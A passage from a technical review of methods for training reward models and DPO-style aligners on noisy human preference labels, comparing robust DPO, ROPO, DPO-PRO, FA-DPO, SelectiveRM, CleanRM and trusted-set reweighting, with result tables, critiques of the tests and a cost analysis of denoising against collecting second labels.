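
| Data and added flips | DPO | Robust DPO, true ε | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 0% | 84.5 | 84.4 | **85.8** |
| HH-RLHF, 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | **82.1** |
| UltraFeedback, 0% | 60.3 | 60.4 | **63.3** |
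| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5 | 55.2 | **60.7** |

The sigmoid loss was ahead even without added flips, so handling them explains only part of its lead. Robust DPO did no better than DPO, even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true noise rate. An unbiased loss may not help much when 20,000 pairs with a noise rate of ε = 0.4 carry about as much information as 800 clean ones.

### ROPO: a tolerant loss with a filter

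*ROPO* combines the sigmoid loss with the ordinary DPO loss, giving the sigmoid loss α times as much weight. The main experiments used α = 14. *ROPO* keeps some of the ordinary loss because it leads to less extreme preferences, which might avoid discrimination against minorities.

The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the margin towards the recorded label, with ε = 0.1 for the losses that need a noise rate. Only the pattern within a row matters, because changing the learning rate would rescale the whole row.

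| Loss | m = 3 | m = 0 | m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Robust DPO | 0.17 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Forward correction | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

ROPO alternates between training with this loss and dropping the pairs with the largest losses, which make up 20% of the data in the main experiments. For each dropped pair, the language model writes several new responses to the prompt. ROPO pairs each original response with each new one, labels the original as better, and adds the candidate pair with the smallest loss to the dataset. These labels assume that the original responses are better than the model's own, which becomes less likely as the model improves.

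The paper argues that its loss also makes flips easier to find. In one experiment with Llama 2, flips made up 60% of the pairs with the largest ROPO losses, compared with about 34% for DPO. However, both losses fall as the margin rises, so they rank the pairs in the same order for any given model. The difference must therefore come from the models trained with each loss. A model trained with ROPO's loss has presumably fitted fewer of the wrong labels, so the losses on those pairs stay high.

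On a Reddit summarisation dataset, GPT-4 compared summaries from a Mistral model with the dataset's preferred ones. With 40% of labels flipped, the model's win rate was 75.8% when trained with ROPO and 49.6% when trained with DPO, a gap of about 26 points. Without added flips, the win rates were 79.0% and 63.0%, a gap of 16 points. The ROPO paper treats the 16-point gap as a sign of noise in the original labels, but ROPO also trains on new responses, which could help even with clean labels.

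The paper calls filtering the most effective component, but its ablation on UltraFeedback points to the loss:

| Version | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| With filtering | 89.44 | 88.20 | **88.07** |
| With filtering and new responses | **91.06** | **88.63** | 87.70 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the noise-tolerant loss raised the win rate by 3.7 points, and filtering added another 1.7. Without added flips, the loss alone did slightly worse than DPO, though that DPO figure came from an earlier model's published result.

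### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation requires no assumption about how the errors arise. It trains the model to do well on the worst data distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded data. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) applied it to DPO as Dr. DPO. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead aims to prepare for users whose preferences differ from those of the people who labelled the data.

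Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that such methods also guard against strange prompts and responses that the model will rarely meet. Their own method, DPO-PRO, treats the prompts and responses as reliable and allows only the preference to be uncertain. It needs an estimate q of the probability that A beats B, which could come from several annotators or repeated queries to a language model. It then uses the least favourable probability within

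q ± √(ρq(1 − q)),

where ρ sets the amount of caution. If the model favours A, DPO-PRO takes the lower end of the range as its target, and if the model favours B, it takes the upper end.

With ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the lower end of the range is 0.81, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.42. With q = 0.6, the range is 0.45 to 0.75. Training then pushes a model that favours either response towards the other, so the best margin is zero. At this ρ, DPO-PRO treats every pair with q between about 0.35 and 0.65 as a tie.

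DPO-PRO therefore handles close calls and divided opinion better than flipped labels. If a pair has only one label, q is 0 or 1, so the range has no width and the method becomes ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing single labels first if more caution is needed.

One of their tests involved a health programme that phones mothers. A language model wrote reward functions for allocating a limited number of calls from health workers, given an instruction such as prioritising young people on low incomes. GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences by judging each pair ten times, and it also judged the final results. The table gives win rates against the reward functions in the training data.

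| Added noise | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **55.0** | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| 30% | 45.0 | 54.8 | **63.9** |

Plain DPO won easily without added noise, so caution can hurt performance when the labels are good. The results with added noise are harder to interpret, because DPO-PRO's win rate rose by 29 points. Noise should not cause such a rise, which suggests that something besides robustness affected the results. The noise moved each q towards one half instead of flipping individual labels. A unanimous judgement became q = 0.7, for which DPO-PRO's target is only 0.56, and an 80/20 judgement became a tie. DPO-PRO may have done well with noise because it changed the language model very little.

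On UltraFeedback with 30% noise, Dr. DPO had the highest win rate as judged by GPT-4o-mini, at 38.8%, followed by DPO at 36.2% and the best version of DPO-PRO at 35.2%. The three methods ranked in the same order when scored with a reward model, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO led at every noise level on that measure. DPO-PRO did lead at 60% noise, but at that level the labels favored the worse response on average, which gives an advantage to a method that learns less from them.

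### A separate flip rate for each pair

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) allow some labels to be more likely to be wrong than others. Their method, FA-DPO, uses forward correction with a separate noise rate for each pair. A logistic regression predicts that rate from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are to the language model, and their implicit rewards. After a warm-up, training alternates between the regression and the language model.

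If the estimated flip rate is 0.5, the pair has no effect. Above 0.5, the push reverses. If the flip rate is 0.9 and the model is undecided between the responses, the push is −0.4, compared with +0.5 for ordinary DPO. RE-PO never reverses a label in this way.

In the main tests, Xu and colleagues removed UltraFeedback pairs with nearly equal scores and flipped labels using a rule based on the same kinds of features. With 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly when trained with FA-DPO and 65.0% when trained with DPO. Its win rate against the starting model was 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with DPO.

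The test is easier than real annotation in one respect, because its errors followed a pattern that a similar regression could learn. The rule flipped the label of every pair whose predicted probability was above 0.8 and left the others alone, rather than flipping labels at random with that probability. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. Even so, its accuracy with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was higher at 40% flips (70.8%) than at 10% (67.2%), perhaps because more flips made the rule easier to detect.

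FA-DPO's features also cannot represent some common biases. They include the size of the difference in length but not which response is longer, because the flip rate must stay the same if the two responses swap places. If annotators favour long answers, their labels are wrong mainly when the shorter answer is better. FA-DPO could learn that pairs with a large difference in length are unreliable, but it would give them the same flip rate whether the longer or the shorter answer was better.

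Xu and colleagues prove that the regression converges quickly to the true flip rates if the language model already predicts people's true preferences. RE-PO's convergence proof requires the same strong assumption.

### Where the guarantees stop

Robust DPO and forward correction need the right ε, which cannot be estimated from a single label per pair. For robust DPO, overestimating ε is more dangerous than underestimating it, which only leaves part of the error in place. If the share of labels naming A is s, the learned probability is (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the earlier example s was 0.74, and the correct ε of 0.1 gave 0.80. Setting ε to 0.2 would give 0.90, and above 0.26 the formula exceeds 1, so the margin grows without limit.

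The same formula can make a model certain of a preference on which people actually disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. If a developer treats the 40% as errors and sets ε to 0.4, the corrected probability is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1, so the model learns that people always prefer A. Symmetric losses give the same result without requiring a value for ε.

A single ε also gives poor corrections when the noise depends on the pair. Suppose ε averages 0.1 but is 0.02 for clear pairs and 0.4 for close ones. If everyone prefers A in a clear pair, 98% of the labels name A, and robust DPO with ε = 0.1 has no finite best margin. In a close pair where 80% prefer A, only 56% of the labels name A, and the correction raises this to just 58%. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses and that their proof does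 not cover this. With a symmetric loss, the noise multiplies each pair's weight by 1 − 2ε, using that pair's own ε, so a model that cannot fit every pair will fit those with cleaner labels better.

Systematic bias is a more serious problem because it can push the error rate above one half for a whole group of pairs. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. Their theorem allows different noise rates for the two positions in a pair, but both must be below one half. This annotator's error rate is 100% on pairs where GPT-3.5's response is better, whichever position it is in. The labels are identical to those of someone who had good reasons to prefer GPT-4 every time. No correction to the loss can distinguish the two cases without other evidence, such as fact checks or a set of trusted pairs.

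## What do side-by-side tests on preference data show?

The broadest comparison of label-noise methods on preference data includes co-teaching, Robust DivideMix and forward correction. Co-teaching hardly improved on plain training, and Robust DivideMix did much better. But the comparison uses single responses labelled good or bad, with some labels flipped at random, so it is only indirect evidence about choices between two responses.

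### How much noise harms plain training

Flipping the same share of labels can reduce accuracy much more on one dataset than on another. When Zhang, Jing and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels to test Collaborative Reward Modeling, a standard reward model trained on HH-RLHF lost 2 points of RewardBench accuracy, while one trained on Skywork-Reward lost 23. HH-RLHF was probably already so noisy that the reward model trained on it had less accuracy to lose.

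Random flips do fairly little harm because they partly cancel out over many similar pairs, but errors that follow a pattern do not cancel out this way. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors using votes from Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The researchers added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. This could make plain training worse, especially when the dataset contained few human votes for each flagged one.

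Gemini 3 Flash also labeled the pairs that people had voted on, and its labels matched 68% of the votes. People agree with one another at about that rate, so this alone does not make Gemini a bad judge. Still, a reward model trained on 110,000 Gemini labels predicted votes on expert-level questions much worse than one trained on 45,000 human labels. Adding the Gemini labels to the human ones did not improve plain training either.

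### SelectiveRM's comparison

Pan and colleagues compared SelectiveRM with plain training and fifteen existing methods. They converted the ratings in three datasets into good and bad labels, then flipped 20% of the training and validation labels. Every method trained a small three-layer network on frozen features from an existing reward model, for up to 600 epochs with early stopping.

The networks predict a number between 0 and 1, and each test label is either 0 or 1. Pan and colleagues report the mean squared error (MSE), the mean absolute error (MAE) and R². R² is 1 minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the labels, so it is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average label. The table shows R² (higher is better) and MAE (lower is better) for some of the methods.

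| Method | HelpSteer, R² | UltraFeedback, R² | PKU-SafeRLHF, R² | HelpSteer, MAE | UltraFeedback, MAE | PKU-SafeRLHF, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 | 0.258 | 0.315 | 0.273 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 | 0.205 | 0.267 | 0.113 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.246 | 0.293 | 0.245 |
| Label Wave | 0.241 | 0.446 | 0.729 | 0.216 | 0.284 | 0.216 |
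| Robust DivideMix | 0.263 | 0.451 | 0.731 | 0.162 | 0.239 | 0.205 |
| SelectMix | 0.270 | 0.453 | 0.741 | 0.204 | 0.267 | 0.199 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 | **0.077** | 0.276 | 0.190 |
| SelectiveRM | **0.308** | **0.461** | **0.772** | 0.087 | **0.145** | **0.074** |

On HelpSteer, R² ranges from 0.087 to 0.308, and Robust DivideMix achieves 80% of SelectiveRM's gain over plain training. On UltraFeedback, all the methods are within 0.07 of one another. The table has no error bars, so SelectiveRM's lead of 0.005 there could easily be chance. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Robust DivideMix achieves about two thirds of SelectiveRM's gain. Co-teaching gains only 0.02 to 0.03 on each dataset, about the same as forward correction.

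Label Wave, which only determines when to stop training, achieves 67% to 77% of SelectiveRM's gain. The other methods also stopped early, using the noisy validation labels, so the choice of stopping point seems to matter a lot in these long runs. It would probably matter less for a reward model trained for one or two epochs.

The MAE columns give a different order, but they are a poor guide because MAE rewards overconfidence. If a response has a 70% chance of being good, predicting 0.7 gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives only 0.30. The expected squared errors are 0.21 and 0.30, so MSE, and therefore R², favours predicting the true probability.

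### Partial transport

SelectiveRM uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of items. Here it matches the recorded labels with the network's predictions. The cost of matching label i with prediction j is

squared distance between responses i and j + loss of prediction j on label i,

where the distance comes from the frozen features. Suppose a response has the label "bad", but the network gives it a 0.9 probability of being good. Matching the label with that prediction costs 2.30. A similar response, at a squared distance of 0.3, has a prediction of 0.8, so that match costs 0.3 + 1.61 = 1.91. An unrelated response has a prediction of 0.1, which fits the label, but its squared distance is 4 and the match costs 4.11.

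Ordinary optimal transport matches every label, while partial transport matches only a share κ of them, chosen to minimize the total cost. The network then trains on the matched labels and predictions. The "bad" label above would be among the first left out, because even its lowest-cost match has a far higher cost than a match between a label and a prediction that agree. If SelectiveRM could match a label only with the prediction for the same response, it would be small-loss selection that keeps a share κ of the labels. Because it can also match a label with predictions for other responses, similar responses can influence which labels it keeps.

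Leaving labels out accounts for most of the benefit. Partial transport without the distance term achieved 83% to 87% of the full method's gain, while using the distance term without leaving any labels out achieved 27% to 78%. The best κ was close to the share of correct labels, so SelectiveRM also needs a noise estimate, which Pan and colleagues obtain from Cleanlab.

According to the theorem in the SelectiveRM paper, the method minimises a tighter upper bound on the error against the true labels. This bound covers only the responses the method keeps, so dropping difficult responses can lower it without improving the predictions on them. The proof also assumes a bounded loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, but the experiments use cross-entropy loss, which is unbounded and doesn't satisfy the inequality.

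### Better rankings or better calibration?

A network can get a higher R² in this test without ranking responses better. Random flips pull the learned probabilities towards one half, as they do for pairs. With 20% of labels flipped, a network that learns the noisy label probabilities exactly predicts 0.2 for a response that is certainly bad and 0.8 for one that is certainly good. It still ranks the good responses above the bad ones, but its MSE against the true labels is 0.04 and its MAE is 0.2.

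This shift could account for nearly all the harm in the table. For a well-calibrated network with a mean squared error (MSE) of M on clean labels, the shift raises the MSE to M + 0.16(0.25 − M). SelectiveRM's results with 5% flips are the closest published figures to a noise-free M.

| Dataset | SelectiveRM's MSE at 5% flips | Expected MSE after the shift | Plain training's MSE at 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
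| HelpSteer | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.083 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.104 | 0.127 | 0.120 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.052 | 0.084 | 0.089 |

Forward correction should undo this shift, but it lowered the MSE only to 0.080, 0.117 and 0.083. Either its noise estimate was poor, or plain training also ranked some responses wrongly. Pan and colleagues do not report classification accuracy, which would help separate the two explanations. The distinction matters for preference pairs because a shift that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which response wins.

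HelpSteer's labels are also very unevenly split between the two classes. Its MSE and R² together imply that only about 10% of the test labels belong to the rarer class. If the training labels have the same split, flipping 20% of them at random leaves 8% of the data correctly labelled as the rarer class and adds 18% wrongly labelled as it. Most of the recorded labels for that class are then wrong, which may help explain HelpSteer's low scores.

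### How much does a small trusted set buy?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, add a small set of trusted labels, 5% of the training data in the main tests. CleanRM works in two stages:

1. A network predicts two error rates for each response: the chance that a good response has the label "bad", and the chance that a bad response has the label "good". CleanRM uses these rates to convert each recorded label into an estimate of the true one. It then adjusts the network until the estimates match the trusted labels on similar responses, again using optimal transport.
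2. The reward model trains on the noisy labels with the loss correction that Natarajan and colleagues introduced in 2013, using each response's own error rates.

If both rates are 0.2, the estimate is 1.33 for a recorded "good" and −0.33 for a recorded "bad". Neither is a possible label, but the estimates average to the right value over many responses. Robust DPO uses the same two numbers as weights at ε = 0.2.

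The noise in this test is more realistic than in the SelectiveRM comparison because each response has its own flip rate, taken from a reward model trained on clean labels. The table shows R² for selected methods.

| Method | Trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | No | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
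| Co-teaching | No | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| GLC | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| L2B | Yes | 0.256 | 0.452 | 0.747 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | **0.343** | **0.483** | **0.803** |

With trusted labels, the best R² was 0.057, 0.025 and 0.034 higher than that of SelectiveRM, the best method without them. The choice of method mattered more than access to trusted labels. SelectiveRM beat GLC and L2B on every dataset, and TrainRef, the second-best method with trusted labels, beat SelectiveRM by at most 0.012.

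A small number of trusted labels may be enough. On UltraFeedback with 20% noise, CleanRM's R² stayed above 0.47 with a fifth of the trusted set, or about 1% of the training data. CleanRM also needed individual error rates. When Pan and colleagues replaced them with one rate for the whole dataset, R² fell to 0.100 on HelpSteer and 0.423 on UltraFeedback.

Two features of the test favour CleanRM. A reward model generated the error rates, so a similar network can learn their pattern, while human errors may be harder to predict. The trusted labels also come from the same source as the test labels, so both follow the same standard. A developer who asks experts to check crowdworkers' choices may find that the experts want different things from an answer. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, a reward model trained only on the trusted labels, which might do fairly well because the frozen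 features already come from a reward model.

### Weighting real preference pairs

Driss and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on choices between two responses, although they did not test co-teaching or DivideMix. They weight each training pair and adjust the weights to lower the loss on a trusted set. After some training, their method calculates how the trusted loss would have changed if each pair had counted slightly more, then raises the weights of helpful pairs and lowers those of harmful ones. A pair with a large loss can therefore keep a high weight if learning from it improves predictions on the trusted set, whereas a small-loss filter would discard it.

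One experiment used 155,577 Arena votes to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model, along with 6,796 trusted pairs on science, mathematics and coding. Weighting lowered the loss on separate test pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. Giving each answer a 50% chance of being preferred would produce a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned little that applied to these questions. In a comparison with methods that discard the least helpful pairs, weighting had a loss of 0.578 and the best of the other methods had 0.619.

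Much of this improvement may come from giving more weight to technical questions rather than from handling wrong labels, since the trusted pairs came from specialist annotators or from checks of mathematical correctness. The experiment with bot votes is a better test of denoising. Its trusted set came from Arena's own expert-level questions, weighting repaired the damage in almost all cases, and the weights of the bot votes fell during training. However, the test set had only 547 pairs, and with some of the larger training sets the weights began to overfit the trusted set.

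Developers could also train on the trusted pairs. Driss and colleagues compared several ways of dividing these pairs between training and setting the weights. The training sets also contained 33,000 ordinary votes. At every budget they tried, the best result came from using 250 trusted pairs to set the weights and training on the rest, so even a small trusted set can be useful for weighting.

Discarding pairs can also change what a model learns from a dataset. In the full set of Arena votes, people preferred the shorter response 40% of the time. When TracIn, one of the discarding methods, kept only 10% of the pairs, the shorter response was preferred in 81% of them, and the test loss rose to 1.74, far worse than random guessing would give.

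The three papers tested different things:

| Paper | Data | Wrong labels | Trusted labels | Methods from image classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveRM | Single responses | Random flips | None | Co-teaching, Robust DivideMix, forward correction, Label Wave and others |
| CleanRM | Single responses | Flip rate varies by response | 5% of training data | Co-teaching, forward correction, L2B, GLC and others, but not DivideMix |
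| Driss and colleagues | Pairs | Arena votes, bots, Gemini labels | 3,000 or 6,796 pairs | Single-step reweighting |

### What random flips leave out

When researchers flip labels at random, they know exactly which ones they changed, but random flips imitate human disagreement poorly. They fall on clear pairs as often as on close ones, and flips on clear pairs are the easiest to find. Tests that use random flips also treat every pair as having a right answer, so a method gets no credit for preserving a minority opinion.

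The stated flip rate can also understate the total noise. Suppose 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, roughly the rate implied by the agreement figures for HH-RLHF. Flipping 40% at random then gives a noise rate of 0.45, and the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues implies that the dataset needs 25 times as many pairs as before the flips. The same flips give a clean dataset a noise rate of 0.40. Results at "40% noise" on HH-RLHF and on a carefully filtered dataset are therefore not comparable, and results with no added flips still reflect the errors already in the labels.

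A more realistic test would use real disagreement between annotators. Researchers could train on one person's choices in a dataset such as MultiPref and test on pairs where several other people agreed. They could also check whether the model still predicts a split where people were divided. CIFAR-10N made the first kind of test possible for images, but none of the three papers above does this for preferences.

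### When the test labels are wrong too

Noise in test labels makes improvements harder to detect, just as noise in validation labels does. If 25% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model scores 75%. A model that picks the better response 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 65%, so the measured difference between them is half the real one. With 1,000 test pairs, chance alone can move each score by about three points, which is enough to hide many of the differences between denoising methods.

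If the errors are not random, the ranking of reward models can be wrong. A reward model that has the same bias towards longer answers as the annotators can score above 75%, while one that correctly ignores length loses points.

### Does a better reward model produce a better policy?

In the SelectiveRM and CleanRM papers, reward models trained with noisy-label methods usually led to better language models. Both papers trained the language models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by the same positive number makes little difference to GRPO, so an improvement in the language model suggests that the reward model ranks responses better, not just that it is better calibrated.

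SelectiveRM raised the safety score of a Qwen2.5 model from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. With 2,000 prompts, a difference that small could be due to chance. The differences were larger in the CleanRM paper, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 with plain training, 0.727 with SelectiveRM and 0.794 with CleanRM. That paper tested six reward models this way, and a higher R² on PKU-SafeRLHF always went with a higher safety score, for both language models and on all three safety tests.

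These safety scores count refusals as safe, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Neither paper checked whether the language models remained helpful. Neither paper trained a language model with rewards from co-teaching or DivideMix, so these results do not show how those methods would affect one.

Other experiments found a weaker link between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance. Lin and colleagues raised Llama 2's win rate by about ten points by removing close calls, although the reward model's accuracy hardly changed. Driss and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they used reward models to rank chatbots. Weights chosen to lower the loss on trusted pairs raised the correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.541 to 0.565, while weights chosen for the ranking itself raised it to 0.625. Developers should therefore measure the outcome they care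 about, even if that takes longer than checking accuracy.

### Denoising or second labels?

The methods differ greatly in what they cost to run:

| Method | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Co-teaching | A second reward model and a noise estimate |
| Vote of ten reward models | Ten extra training runs |
| Selective DPO | Six runs on half the data |
| SelectiveRM | Noise estimate and a matching problem in every batch |
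| CleanRM | Trusted labels and a second network |
| Weighting by Driss and colleagues | Trusted labels and several passes with costly gradients |

Tuning multiplies the compute required, since trying five noise rates takes five runs. Driss and colleagues report that the weighting method needed 58 GPU-hours and 77,000 votes before it offered more benefit for its compute than the less demanding methods. To save compute on larger models, they learned the weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and reused them for models of up to 7 billion parameters, which also improved.

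Labels can easily cost more than the 58 GPU-hours. Assuming a GPU-hour costs $3 and a careful comparison costs 50 cents, the GPU time costs $174, about as much as 350 labels. A second label for each of the 77,000 pairs would cost $38,500.

Labelling each pair a second time reduces noise. If two annotators err independently 25% of the time, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, and only 10% of the agreed labels are wrong. But the same money could buy first labels for new pairs. Two labels on one pair carry about 0.33 bits of information about which response is better, while single labels on two different pairs carry about 0.38 bits in total. If new pairs are easy to generate, labelling them therefore adds more training signal than relabelling the whole dataset.

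A sample of second labels is still worth buying because it provides an estimate of the error rate ε, which would otherwise be a guess. At the assumed price, 2,000 second labels cost $1,000. With an agreement rate of 62.5%, the margin of error is about two points, which puts ε between roughly 0.23 and 0.27 if annotators err independently. This estimate can be used to set the share of pairs that co-teaching or SelectiveRM keeps, and the same labels show which kinds of pairs people disagree about.
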